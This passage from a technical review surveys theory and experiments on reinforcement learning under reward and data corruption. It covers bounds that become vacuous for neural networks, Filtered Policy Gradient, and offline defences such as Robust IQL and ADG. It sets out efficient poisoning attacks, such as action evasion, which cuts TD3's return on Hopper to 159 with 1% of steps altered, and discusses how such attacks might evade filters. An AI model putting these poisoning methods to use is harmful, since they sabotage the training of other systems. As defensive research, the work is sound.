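Some theorems for live training measure corruption as the fraction of steps affected. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) studies tabular Q-learning in which each step has a probability ε of delivering an arbitrary reward and next state. Its bound includes an unavoidable error that grows with ε, and an attack on 0.5% of the steps corresponds to ε = 0.005. But in this model, as in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, the adversary can corrupt only steps selected at random. In a task that gives one reward at the end of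 1,000 steps, an adversary free to choose the steps could falsify every reward by altering 0.1% of them, while random corruption of 0.5% would falsify only one reward in 200 on average.

A third way is to add up the sizes of the changes, as Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022) do in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far each change shifts the expected reward plus the value of the next state, so one change counts for at most 1. Their budget, ζ, limits the sum over all episodes separately for each position in the episode. If the adversary replaces five steps per episode and spreads them evenly over the 1,000 positions, it hits each position in 0.5% of the episodes, so ζ is at most 0.005T over T episodes.

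The offline sequel, *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, also sums over positions, so the same attack can have a ζ of 5T there. The two guarantees still match because the 2022 bound has an extra factor of H. In a linear MDP with d features, both allow an average loss of order 5d per episode, although no policy can lose more than 1. For attacks of this kind, a bound that tolerates a constant fraction of corruption may therefore tolerate corruption in only about 1/(Hd) of the steps, which is 0.01% for 1,000-step episodes and ten features.

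### Assumptions that a neural network breaks

The arithmetic so far assumes that the theorems' conditions hold, but the linear proofs require fixed, known features, and a network learns its own. An engineer could freeze a trained network and use the outputs of its last hidden layer as features, because the final layer only takes a weighted sum of them. But the network learned these features from data that the adversary corrupted, and nothing ensures that they fit the returns of every policy. A last hidden layer with 512 units also gives d = 512, and the linear lower bound for offline data then rules out robustness once ε reaches 1/512, or about 0.2%. Tran and colleagues add that deep models often have more features than there are recorded episodes. Zhang and colleagues write that their assumptions fail on the MuJoCo robots on which they tested a neural version of their algorithm.

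Theorems for general function classes assume realisability and completeness instead of fixed features. Realisability means that the learner can represent the function that gives the true best return. Completeness is stricter. It means that, for any function g that gives each next state a value between 0 and 1, the learner can represent the function that maps each state and action to the expected reward plus the expected g. The proofs need this because the algorithms work backwards from the end of the episode and fit a function to such a sum at each step.

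A table satisfies completeness because it can represent any function. A linear MDP satisfies it because the expected value of any function g of the next state is a weighted sum of the features. But in a deterministic simulator, that expected value is g at the next state, so the network would have to reproduce g however jagged it was. With continuous states, no network of fixed size can do this for every g.

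The theory allows the functions to fit only approximately, but Ye and colleagues treat a model that is wrong by up to ζ′ at every step as corruption of ζ′T. In a linear MDP with 100-step episodes and ten features, their bound then includes an average loss of ζ′ × 100 × 10. If ζ′ is 0.001, this loss is 1, the entire return, even without an adversary.

The guarantees also depend on coverage. In the theorems of Zhang and colleagues, κ is infinite if the best policy uses a direction of the feature space that the starting states do not cover. In natural policy gradient with a neural policy, the features are the derivatives of each action's log-probability with respect to the network's weights. There is one feature per weight, and the features change with each update, so κ may not stay small even if it starts small. The bound is weaker if the agent has to explore to get coverage. With ε = 1% and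 other factors set to 1, the bound for the exploring version, d²·ε^(1/7), exceeds a return of 100 once d, the number of features, reaches 14.

Offline, the corresponding condition is that the average squared difference between any two functions in the class, measured on the data, must be at least a constant times the square of their largest difference anywhere. The corruption term in the bound is ζ/n divided by this constant, where n is the number of episodes. For linear models the constant is at most of order 1/d. But two neural networks can agree on the whole dataset and differ in a region that the data never reach, in which case the constant is zero and the bound is infinite.

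The algorithms for general function classes also need a usable confidence set, which contains all the functions that fit the past data almost as well as the best one. How much these functions disagree about a state and action determines the bonus for exploring it or, offline, the penalty for relying on it. Corruption makes the true function fit the data worse, so the set must grow to still include it. Ye and colleagues explain that with ordinary regression the set's squared radius has to rise from about ln N, where N measures the size of the function class, to ζ + ln N. The regret then returns to ζ√T. They restore the additive form by giving uncertain data less weight.

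The disagreement is a maximum over the functions in the set, which is hard to compute for networks. The 2023 offline paper describes the resulting bonus as unstable and seldom used in practice. Its theorem assumes that the class of possible bonuses is not too complex. Its implementation replaces the bonus with the spread of predictions among ten networks, which can be justified for linear MDPs but is not covered by the theorem for networks.

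The learner also has to know how much corruption, ζ, to expect. Ye and colleagues show that if ζ is unknown, the learner can use a guess, but the guarantee then holds only up to the guessed amount. Above it, the regret can be of order T, the number of episodes. They suggest a guess of about √T, which for a million episodes is 1,000, or 0.1% of T.

### Eluder dimension

When these assumptions do hold, Ye and colleagues obtain an additive bound for nonlinear functions. Apart from logarithms, the regret is at most of order

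√(T·H·E·ln N) + ζ·E,

where E is the sum of the eluder dimensions of the function classes for the H steps. Since returns are at most 1, the bound becomes vacuous when ζ/T reaches 1/E.

The eluder dimension of a function class is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which no input's value can be predicted from the values at earlier inputs. A value is unpredictable if two functions in the class agree closely on all the earlier inputs but differ by more than a chosen tolerance on this one. For straight lines, the heights at two well-separated points determine the line, so the height at any point between them is predictable. A table of ten entries has an eluder dimension of ten, because knowing some entries doesn't help predict the others. For linear functions of d features, the dimension is of order d times a logarithm.

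A ReLU unit, a common building block of neural networks, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs zero if the result is negative. The constant can make the output zero everywhere except in a small cap around one direction. In many dimensions, a huge number of such caps fit on a sphere, and a measurement at the centre of one reveals nothing about the centres of the others. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use this to prove that the eluder dimension of a single ReLU unit with d inputs is at least

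(R/(4τ))^(d/2),

where R limits the size of the weights and τ is the tolerance. With 20 inputs and R/τ = 40, this is 10^10. The corresponding figure for linear functions is about 74, apart from a constant. At an eluder dimension of 10^10, the bound of Ye and colleagues tolerates at most one part in ten billion of corruption.

More training does not make the regret bound useful. The tolerance in the theorem shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so the eluder dimension of a ReLU unit with d inputs grows at least as fast as T^(d/4), ignoring logarithms. With more than four inputs, it grows faster than T, and the regret bound then grows faster than the largest possible regret.

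Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that the dimension is exponential for networks with one layer. For a leaky ReLU, which has a small slope where an ordinary ReLU is flat, Li and colleagues give an upper bound equal to the linear figure times the square of the ratio between the unit's largest and smallest slopes. With slopes of 1 and 0.01, this multiplies the linear figure by 10,000, which is large but not exponential. But Dong and colleagues point out that two layers of leaky units can reproduce an ordinary ReLU, which makes the dimension exponential again.

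One objection is that the eluder dimension is a poor measure, and Li and colleagues mention several works in which guarantees based on it turned out to be too loose. They also show that the theory is not limited to models that are effectively linear. A parity function on d bits multiplies some of d inputs, each 1 or −1. The class of these functions has an eluder dimension of at most d, but a generalised linear model would need about 2^(d/2) features to represent it.

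For neural networks, part of the difficulty is the learning problem itself. Dong and colleagues consider a bandit whose actions are directions in d-dimensional space and whose reward comes from one ReLU unit. The reward is zero except in a small cap around an unknown direction, so the learner sees only zeros until it hits the cap. They prove that, even with no noise and no adversary, finding an action within τ of the best takes on the order of (1/τ)^(d−2) attempts, which is 10^18 for τ = 0.1 and d = 20. A robustness theorem must also hold when the adversary does nothing, so no such theorem can guarantee efficient learning of the best action for every network of this kind.

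The usual optimistic algorithms can fail even when the true reward is linear. If the rewards an algorithm allows for include two-layer networks, a high peak could always lie in some direction it has not tried. Each attempt rules out only a tiny fraction of the possible peaks, and Dong and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs exponentially many attempts.

Practical tasks are evidently easier than this, since deep agents do learn them. A useful theorem would need an assumption that excludes hidden peaks and still holds for the tasks engineers care about. Dong and colleagues instead aim for a weaker goal, a policy that small changes to its parameters would not noticeably improve. The number of samples their algorithm needs to find such a policy depends on the complexity of the model. The algorithm assumes clean data, deterministic rewards and deterministic transitions. A version for corrupted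 data would still not show how far this policy is from the best one.

### Attempts since 2025

Tran and colleagues address the large number of features. In comparing their work with earlier results, they call a bound "non-vacuous" if the gap can approach zero on clean data even when there are more features than episodes. This is an improvement, but the bound can still exceed the greatest possible return when the data are corrupt. With 100-step episodes, ten relevant features, perfect coverage of the best policy and 1% corruption, their bound H³√(sκε) is about 316,000, while the greatest possible return is 100. The theorem also requires a known list of features that includes the relevant ones, which a network does not supply in advance.

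Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, get closer to a meaningful number for neural networks, but only for contextual bandits. These are one-step problems in which the learner sees a situation, picks an action and receives a reward, as when a website chooses an advert for a visitor. An adversary may falsify the rewards in C rounds. The regret over T rounds is at most of order

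√(T·A·(C + ln|F|)),

where A is the number of actions and |F| is the number of reward functions that the learner considers. With ten actions, 1% corruption and enough rounds for ln|F| to be negligible, the average loss is at most about √(10 × 0.01) = 0.32 out of 1. With two actions it is 0.14.

The algorithm fits a reward function to the previous phase's data by ordinary regression. It then favours the action with the highest predicted reward but still chooses the others often enough to check the predictions. There are only ten actions, so it can keep testing all of them and does not need a small eluder dimension. The ReLU bandit of Dong and colleagues is harder because it has infinitely many directions to test.

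The class F can be a neural network. A network with 10,000 16-bit weights has 2^160,000 possible settings, so ln|F| is about 111,000. With 1% corruption, the bound on the average loss is 1.1 after a million rounds, which is vacuous, and falls to 0.33 after 100 million. These figures leave out constants and logarithms. They also assume that one setting of the network matches the true rewards exactly and that the regression finds a nearly optimal fit, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

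Qin and Zhang's result does not extend directly to an agent that acts over many steps. In their model, the situations arrive independently of the learner's earlier actions, and the adversary can change only the rewards. A robot's actions determine which states it sees next, and an adversary that controls the simulator can change those states too.

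## Does Filtered Policy Gradient work with neural networks?

Filtered Policy Gradient's proof does not cover neural networks, so Zhang and colleagues built a neural version and tested it by training simulated robots while an adversary corrupted 1% of the episodes. It withstood the attack they tried. Other researchers have since found attacks that do much more damage with a small amount of corruption, but no published experiment appears to have tested them on this algorithm.

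### From linear regression to TRPO

The neural version builds on TRPO, a deep algorithm closely related to natural policy gradient. TRPO repeatedly collects a batch of experience and changes the network's weights to make actions with better-than-expected results more likely. For every recorded step, it computes the gradient of the action's log-probability, which has one number per weight and shows how to change the weights to make the action more likely. It also estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. TRPO then finds the weight change that best predicts the advantages from the gradients. This is a least-squares problem, like the regression in the linear algorithm, so Zhang and colleagues apply the SEVER filter to it.

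They also changed the filter. Unlike the version in the theorem, the neural version takes an upper limit on ε as an input and deletes the same share of every batch, even if nothing looks wrong. By default, it makes four passes and deletes the highest-scoring ε/2 of the steps in each, or 2ε in total. Zhang and colleagues report that this fixed rule is simpler and works better in practice.

The filter deletes individual steps, but the adversary corrupts whole episodes. With ε set to 1%, the filter deletes 500 of the 25,000 steps in a batch. One corrupted episode of 1,000 steps contains 1,000 false rewards, so at least 500 of them stay in the batch.

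### Six simulated robots

The experiment used six tasks from the MuJoCo simulator, including Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, and Humanoid, the hardest of the six. In 1% of the episodes, the attacker flipped the sign of every reward and multiplied it by a constant δ (unrelated to the δ in the theorems). Zhang and colleagues tried δ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, kept the most harmful value for each algorithm, and ran everything with three random seeds.

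The attack is meant to reverse the weight change, so that the policy gets worse with each update. If the corrupted episodes otherwise resemble the clean ones, the average reward signal is 0.99 − 0.01δ times the true one, so it changes sign only when δ exceeds 99. For δ = 4 the factor is 0.95, which should hardly affect learning. For δ = 64 it is 0.35, and the rare but large false rewards also make the updates much noisier.

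Plain TRPO learned well without an attack and failed completely at δ = 64, the most harmful value in all six tasks. On Humanoid it still learned well at δ = 1, 2 and 4, which Zhang and colleagues see as support for their theorem on false rewards of ordinary size. They also trained both versions on Half-Cheetah with δ = 100, where the average signal is slightly negative. Plain TRPO learned to run backwards, while the filtered version learned to run forwards.

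With or without the attack, the filtered version matched plain TRPO's performance on clean data in all six tasks. On Humanoid, it did so for every δ tested. Raising δ made the corrupted data more harmful but also easier to detect, so the filter caught a larger share of it.

The theorem does not explain this success. With 1% corruption, its bound is vacuous for a linear agent at γ = 0.99 and even looser at γ = 0.995, the value used in these experiments.

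Zhang and colleagues list several limits of their algorithm. The filter needs a table with one row for each step in the batch and one column for each weight of the network. For 25,000 steps and 10,000 weights, this is 250 million numbers, or a gigabyte at four bytes each. With ten million weights, the same batch would need a terabyte. The algorithm also cannot explore by itself. Zhang and colleagues tested the filter only with TRPO, leaving open whether it could protect PPO (proximal policy optimisation) or SAC (soft actor-critic), two other popular algorithms.

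### How to do more damage with fewer corrupted steps

Xu and colleagues object that reward flipping is an inefficient attack, so surviving it is weak evidence of robustness. They propose an attack called action evasion. The attacker picks an action for each state, usually at random, and subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the agent takes that action or, if actions are continuous, one close to it. The attacker leaves all other rewards unchanged.

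In the corridor, an attacker could subtract 1 from the reward whenever the robot steps right from square 3. That step is worth 0.9, so it now appears to be worth −0.1, which is worse than never docking. A competent robot learns to stay in the left part of the corridor and then steps right from square 3 only when it explores. Suppose it acts at random on 5% of its steps and spends a fifth of its time in square 3. Half of its random actions there go right, so the attacker has to alter only 0.5% of all steps, whereas the earlier bonus for hitting the left wall requires altering nearly every step.

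Xu and colleagues prove this under the assumption that, in any environment with fixed rules, the learner finds a nearly optimal policy and takes non-optimal actions on only a small share q of its steps. The environment with penalties also has fixed rules, so the assumption applies there too. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy in that environment avoids every penalised action. With discrete actions, the attacker therefore alters at most a share q of the steps, apart from a small allowance for runs in which learning fails. The attacker has to alter fewer steps when the learner settles on its policy sooner. Reward flipping lacks this advantage, because the attacker has to keep falsifying the rewards for the behaviour it wants the agent to continue.

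The damage depends on what the agent can still do. In a maze with a single correct route, penalising one turn on it can keep the agent from reaching the exit. In an open space, the agent can avoid the penalised moves and lose little time. For such cases Xu and colleagues propose a second attack, called action inducing, which picks a random action in each state and penalises all the others.

In the tests, the attacks targeted TD3, a deep algorithm that learns from stored experience, as it trained on Hopper, a one-legged MuJoCo robot. The attacker could alter at most 1% of the 600,000 training steps. The table gives the return of the best policy the agent found during training, averaged over ten runs.

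| Attack on 1% of steps | Best return |
|---|---|
| None | 3,502 |
| Fixed change at random steps | 3,482 |
| Reward flipping | 3,157 |
| Action inducing | 963 |
| Action evasion | 159 |

Under action evasion, the agent hardly ever found a useful policy, even temporarily. Its best return was still 2,845 when 0.5% of the steps were attacked, but only 23 at 2%. SAC withstood somewhat more attacked steps. Its best return was 2,220 at 1%, with large differences between runs, but fell to 55 at 2%. The attacks failed in a few cases, such as a moon-landing task with one variant of deep Q-learning.

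The attacker doesn't need to know the learning algorithm or how the environment works. VA2C-P, an earlier attack from *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020), uses more information. Its attacker imitates the learner to predict its next policy, then decides which updates to poison and how. Xu and colleagues compared the two attacks under the limits from that paper, using PPO on Swimmer, another MuJoCo robot. They gave VA2C-P the learning algorithm but not the network's weights. Over 600 episodes, the average return was 30.1 without an attack, 25.5 under VA2C-P and 14.8 under action evasion. It fell to −2.2 when the attacker penalised the actions of an expert policy, which it would have to obtain beforehand. Action evasion took 136 seconds to compute and VA2C-P took 7,050.

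This comparison covers only one task and one algorithm. The PPO implementation also learned poorly without an attack, judging by the best achievable return on Swimmer, which Xu and colleagues put at about 120. Still, the comparison suggests that an attacker does not need a detailed model of the learner.

### Was the original test too weak?

The drop from 3,157 to 159 makes the test by Zhang and colleagues look weaker than it was. In their comparison, Xu and colleagues flipped rewards without a multiplier. This corresponds to δ = 1, which did not harm plain TRPO on Humanoid either. Flipping 1% of the rewards leaves about 98% of the average signal. The timing probably weakened the attack further. An attacker who flips every reward until the allowance runs out makes all 6,000 flips early in a run of 600,000 steps, and the agent has the rest of the run to recover. Zhang and colleagues used multipliers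 of up to 64 and corrupted episodes throughout training.

Zhang and colleagues also count corrupted episodes, whereas the other group counts corrupted steps, and 1% of steps can affect far more than 1% of episodes. On Hopper, each penalty was 25 and the penalties in one episode could not exceed 2,500, so the attacker could alter at most 100 steps per episode. Using the whole allowance of 6,000 steps took at least 60 episodes. If every episode had lasted the full 1,000 steps, those 60 episodes would be 10% of the run, ten times the share that Zhang and colleagues allowed. The actual share depends on how often the robot fell over, which ends an episode early. If action evasion did defeat Filtered Policy Gradient, that would not necessarily contradict the theorem, even for a linear agent.

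The main objection remains that Zhang and colleagues tuned only the size of the false rewards, and the filter detects large ones most easily. Their attack ruined plain TRPO, but a defence needs to be tested against an attacker who knows about it and tries to get around it. Such an attacker would also choose which actions to penalise, and when.

Action evasion might be harder to filter. An average step on Hopper earns at most about 4, so a penalty of 25 lowers the reward to about −21. A flip with δ = 5 would produce a false reward of similar size, and on Humanoid the filter caught less of the corrupted data when δ was small. Most of the penalties also come early in training, before the agent has learned to avoid them. With 100 altered steps in every 1,000-step episode, 10% of a batch would be corrupt, while the filter set for ε = 1% deletes only 2%. However, penalties for similar actions produce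 gradients that point in similar directions, which is the pattern the filter looks for. Without an experiment, it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

Neither group ran this experiment. Xu and colleagues attacked versions of deep Q-learning, DDPG (an older relative of TD3), TD3, SAC and PPO, all without a filter.

### Later tests

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of Filtered Policy Gradient against action evasion or any similarly efficient attack. Experiments with provably robust algorithms are rare in general. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) notes that the theoretical literature usually offers no practical implementations or experiments.

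Their own experiments come closest to the missing test. They trained attackers to lower the learner's true reward by poisoning 40% of the steps. In a 5×5 grid, natural policy gradient without the filter scored 242 points per episode on clean data and 229 under an attacker trained against it. The attacker could change each reward by at most 1, so this result fits the theorem on false rewards of ordinary size. PPO, navigating a three-dimensional scene from camera images, fell from 123.5 points to about 84, although the attackers had trained against other learners. Randomly changing the rewards lowered its score to 93. The grid learner lost about 5% and the image-based one about a third, but the tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the neural network alone.

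Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested robust Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm designed to withstand reward poisoning. It needs an estimate of the total corruption, and the recommendation is to set this at least as high as the true amount. In this experiment the recommended setting was about 120, or 12.7 if the amount was unknown. The algorithm did worse than ordinary Thompson sampling with either setting. It did slightly better with 0.5, which is far below the actual corruption and so outside the recommendation. Similarly, the variant of neural Filtered Policy Gradient that worked best in practice was not the one in the theorem.

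Most recent work on robust PPO and SAC concerns disturbances after training rather than poisoned training data. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of 23 algorithms, which includes several robust variants of PPO and SAC but not Filtered Policy Gradient. Chen, Hu and colleagues train each algorithm by its own method for the normal task, freeze the policy and then test it with changed friction, noisy sensors, delayed actions and other disturbances. The robust methods outscored the standard ones by an average of 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 under the most severe. These results do not show how the algorithms would cope with poisoned training data.

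*RoAd-RL* (2026) is another benchmark, with attacks that perturb what the agent observes. On LunarLander, PPO sometimes scored higher under attack than without it. *RoAd-RL* warns against reading this as robustness, because the PPO agent was hardly better than a random one even without an attack, so it had little performance to lose.

Some recent studies corrupt the training data, but often with mild attacks. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) presents an algorithm that makes fewer errors than its competitors when coin tosses replace 1% of the episode rewards. Coin tosses do not favour any particular wrong policy, so they are much easier to withstand than the same number of deliberately chosen rewards. The attacker in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a study of wireless networks, flips the sign of the reward or shrinks it whenever the agent is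 doing well. This attack is more selective than flipping every reward, but it does not use large multipliers or steer the agent away from chosen actions.

The same question arises in federated reinforcement learning, where several agents train separately and a server combines their updates. *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (2024) proves guarantees for such a system and reports good results on MuJoCo when the malicious agents send random noise. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the existing attacks and defences have limitations, and adds a stronger attack to the usual tests.

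*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024) offers a more practical defence. During training, its method estimates both the distribution of the rewards and the perturbation, so it does not need to know the perturbation in advance. It works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. It had the highest return, or tied for it, in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best competing method. However, these results are little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who designs a perturbation specifically to defeat it.

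Even a strong attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) shows that some environments are intrinsically robust, meaning that an attacker with a limited budget cannot install the target policy whichever algorithm the agent uses. For linear MDPs, it distinguishes these environments from vulnerable ones by solving an optimisation problem. This test relies on linearity, so it cannot be used to determine whether a deep agent withstands an attack on a MuJoCo robot because of its algorithm or because of the task. If the same attack succeeds against an undefended agent, as it did against plain TRPO in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the task is at least vulnerable to that attack.

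## Do methods built on offline theory recover from corrupted datasets?

Experiments with corrupted datasets are easier to find than tests of Filtered Policy Gradient, because anyone can download a standard offline dataset, corrupt part of it and train an agent on the result. In these experiments, several methods recover much of the return lost to corruption. One of them, uncertainty weighting, comes directly from the proofs for general function classes. The others draw less on theory, and the attacks tested are much milder than those the theorems allow.

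### Giving uncertain records less weight

The algorithm in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* fits its return estimates by least squares, but divides each record's squared error by a number σ². It chooses σ² as follows:

1. Start with σ² = 1 for every record.
2. For each record, find the two functions in the class that disagree most about its state and action, relative to how much they disagree on the whole dataset. This ratio is the record's uncertainty, U.
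3. Set σ² to U/α, where α is a chosen constant, or to 1 if U/α is smaller than 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, since the new weights also change U, until no σ² more than doubles in one round.

In the tabular case, U is roughly one over the square root of the total weight of all records that share a state and action. Suppose α is 0.1. A state-action pair with 100 records has U = 0.1, so its records keep their full weight. A pair with four records starts at U = 0.5, which raises σ² to 5. The four records now count for less, so U rises, and σ² grows to 11 and then 17 before the algorithm stops.

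The method limits the damage from false records where there are few genuine ones to outweigh them, but it does not detect false records, because U depends on the state and action and not on the reward. In a table, the weights do not change the estimate for a rare state-action pair, because they scale down all its records equally. The benefit comes from the pessimistic penalty, which is U times the radius of the confidence set. With weights, the radius is of order αζ + √(ln N), and the theory sets α in proportion to 1/ζ, so the radius no longer grows with the corruption ζ. Common actions then keep a small penalty while rare ones get a large one. In a neural network, the weights also reduce the influence of uncertain records on the shared parameters, and so on estimates for other states and actions.

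The practical version, UWMSG, replaces U with the spread of predictions among ten networks and treats α as a setting to tune. Tuning α by the agent's true return requires an uncorrupted test environment.

UWMSG extends MSG, an offline algorithm that also uses an ensemble but weights all records equally, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the weights. Over three simulated robots and four kinds of attack, the average return rose from 1,084 with MSG to 2,213 with UWMSG. Two thirds of this gain came from Half-Cheetah, where returns are largest. On Hopper, the average rose by 29%. Attacks could still do great damage. On Half-Cheetah, UWMSG earned 7,300 with random false rewards but only 1,017 with adversarial ones. Even so, the overall gain is good evidence that an idea from a robustness proof can help a deep agent.

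### Why imitation resists corruption

*Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) found that existing offline algorithms are vulnerable to corrupted data, especially false next states. Its method, Robust IQL, builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which withstands corruption better than most others.

Many offline algorithms move the policy towards whatever action their network rates highest, so one falsely high rating can mislead the agent. IQL instead trains its policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each one exponentially by its advantage, which is how much better it turned out than expected. With a coefficient of 3, an action with an advantage of 0.5 gets 20 times the weight of one with −0.5. False rewards can change these weights, but they cannot make the policy imitate an action that the dataset does not contain.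 He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, compare this step to supervised learning and argue that it shares the same resistance to noise. Random errors added to the recorded actions, for example, point in different directions and largely cancel out.

The value estimates are more fragile. IQL learns them from targets that add the reward to the estimated value of the next state. If a false next state happens to look very good or very bad, the target can be wrong by a huge amount, and with squared error the pull on the network grows in proportion to the mistake. Robust IQL makes three changes:

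- Observation normalisation subtracts the dataset average from each component of the state and divides by the standard deviation, so that all components have a similar scale.
- The Huber loss equals a squared error for small mistakes but grows only linearly for large ones. With the threshold at 1, a target that is wrong by 100 pulls no harder than one that is wrong by 1.
- Quantile estimates come from an ensemble of networks. The algorithm uses a chosen low quantile of their predictions, which is cautious without depending on the most pessimistic network.

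Yang and colleagues tested the three parts of Robust IQL by corrupting states, actions, rewards and next states independently, each in 20% of the records. This left about 41% (0.8⁴) of the records untouched. Robust IQL performed best with all three parts.

### The usual test

Most of these studies use D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot data. The experimenters alter about 30% of the records, train an agent on the altered data and measure its return in the uncorrupted environment. They scale this return so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

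The random version adds noise of up to one standard deviation ("scale 1") to each component of the state, action or next state. It replaces rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30, because smaller errors do little harm. The gradient-based version first trains an agent, then adjusts each chosen record, within the same limits, to lower the return that the agent's network predicts.

The table shows scores from He et al. for each kind of random corruption, averaged over Half-Cheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. The last column shows their own method, RPEX, which continues training in the environment after the offline phase.

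| Altered part of the record | IQL | Robust IQL | Robust IQL, then RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 35.3 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| Actions | 67.0 | 68.4 | 103.1 |
| Rewards | 58.1 | 66.1 | 91.6 |
| Next states | 17.6 | 55.5 | 63.9 |

Robust IQL improves results most when next states are corrupted, where the Huber loss should help most. Corrupted current states remain a problem even after further training. One likely reason is that the policy takes these states as input. The dataset then pairs an action that suited one state with a different state, and limiting the influence of extreme targets cannot repair the mismatch.

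Corruption makes the offline policy give some probability to many bad actions, which wastes time when the agent begins to explore. RPEX addresses this by freezing the offline policy and training a second one beside it. At each step both propose an action, and the agent is more likely to take the one with the higher estimated return. An extra term penalises actions with a negative advantage, and the penalty is larger if the policy that proposed the action gave it a low probability.

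During this phase, He and colleagues corrupt each new record with a probability of 50%, but only as the agent stores it, so the agent always sees the true state. The average score rises from 58.4 to 75.2, compared with 66.6 for the same two-policy method without the penalty. Some settings depend on which part of the data is corrupt, which an engineer would not usually know. The supporting derivation places the penalty inside an exponential, but the algorithm adds it outside, where a large penalty can produce a negative "probability".

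### Sequence models and repaired data

Decision Transformer treats a recorded episode as a sequence, like text, and predicts each action from the preceding steps and the return the user asks for, without estimating values. Robust Decision Transformer also randomly blanks some of its internal inputs, gives some samples less weight, and gradually replaces suspicious actions and rewards with its own predictions.

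*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, to repair the dataset before any agent trains on it.

1. Train a first diffusion model on short stretches of the recorded episodes, using only high levels of added noise. At these levels the added noise swamps the corruption, so the model does not learn to reproduce it.
2. Use this model to estimate how much noise each record contains, and flag records above a threshold.
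3. Train a second diffusion model on the unflagged records.
4. Use the second model to reconstruct the flagged records from their neighbours, then train any offline algorithm on the repaired dataset.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, deleting the flagged records did not consistently help IQL or Robust IQL, although deletion is simpler than repair and is what the SEVER filter does in Filtered Policy Gradient. Repair worked better even when they used their knowledge of which records were corrupted to delete every one that the detector had missed. An offline agent cannot replace the information lost with the deleted records.

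The next table gives average scores over 12 tasks with walking robots, a kitchen robot and a robotic hand. Some of the tasks use only 1% or 10% of the original data. Each arrow points from the score on the corrupted dataset to the score with ADG.

| Corruption of 30% of the data | IQL | Robust IQL | Decision Transformer | Robust Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, states | 24.9 → 37.4 | 24.7 → 40.2 | 45.0 → 58.3 | 51.9 → 57.8 |
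| Random, states, actions and rewards | 19.0 → 34.0 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 51.8 → 55.7 |
| Gradient-based, states | 32.2 → 37.9 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 51.3 → 57.6 |
| Gradient-based, states, actions and rewards | 33.6 → 42.0 | 27.5 → 39.4 | 47.8 → 54.1 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

ADG improves every average but does not recover all the lost performance. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues set 30% of the recorded actions to zero. The average score on three walking robots fell from 60.2 with clean data to 8.3, and ADG raised it to 36.5.

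ADG's theorem shows that enough added noise makes clean and corrupted data almost indistinguishable to the first model. The proof treats the corruption as Gaussian noise and assumes that the model can learn whenever the two distributions are close enough. The theorem does not bound the return of an agent trained on the repaired data.

In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) change only the optimiser. Before each update of the value network, their method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the error most. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions that still work after a small change to the weights, and Xu and Chen expect such solutions to be less sensitive to corrupted data.

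Xu and Chen tested the method on false states and on mixtures of false states, actions and rewards, because Robust IQL still struggles with both. With random corruption, the method raised the average score from 34.5 to 44.4 for IQL and from 34.0 to 39.5 for Robust IQL. With gradient-based corruption, IQL rose from 22.5 to 36.0, while Robust IQL rose only from 38.2 to 40.1. Robust IQL got worse in four of its 12 settings. They used three random seeds and chose the distance separately for each robot and type of attack, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. The method comes from research on how well networks generalise, and no theorem about corruption supports it.

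An algorithm with no special protection against corruption can still do well. *Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) presents a general offline method and tests it with up to 40% of the actions in the data replaced by random ones. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, the method beat its competitors at every level of corruption tested.

### Are the tests hard enough?

Robust IQL clearly beats plain IQL in the first table, but in only one of four rows in the second. Part of the reason is how the experimenters corrupt states. Liu and colleagues alter a state wherever it appears in the episode, so each change affects both the record that starts in that state and the one that ends there. Altering 30% of the states therefore corrupts 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of the records. But results vary even with nearly the same protocol. With random noise in the states of 30% of the records,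 Robust IQL scored 78.3 on Hopper in He and colleagues' experiments and 44.1 in Xu and Chen's.

The gradient-based attacks are also surprisingly weak. In six of the eight comparisons in the second table, agents without ADG scored higher under the gradient-based attack than under random noise. A capable attacker would never do worse than random noise, because it could always use random noise instead. When the attacks include rewards, the size of the false rewards may explain part of the difference. The random attack draws them from between −30 and 30, whereas the gradient-based attack only flips the sign of the true reward, which is at most about 4 for a typical step on Hopper.

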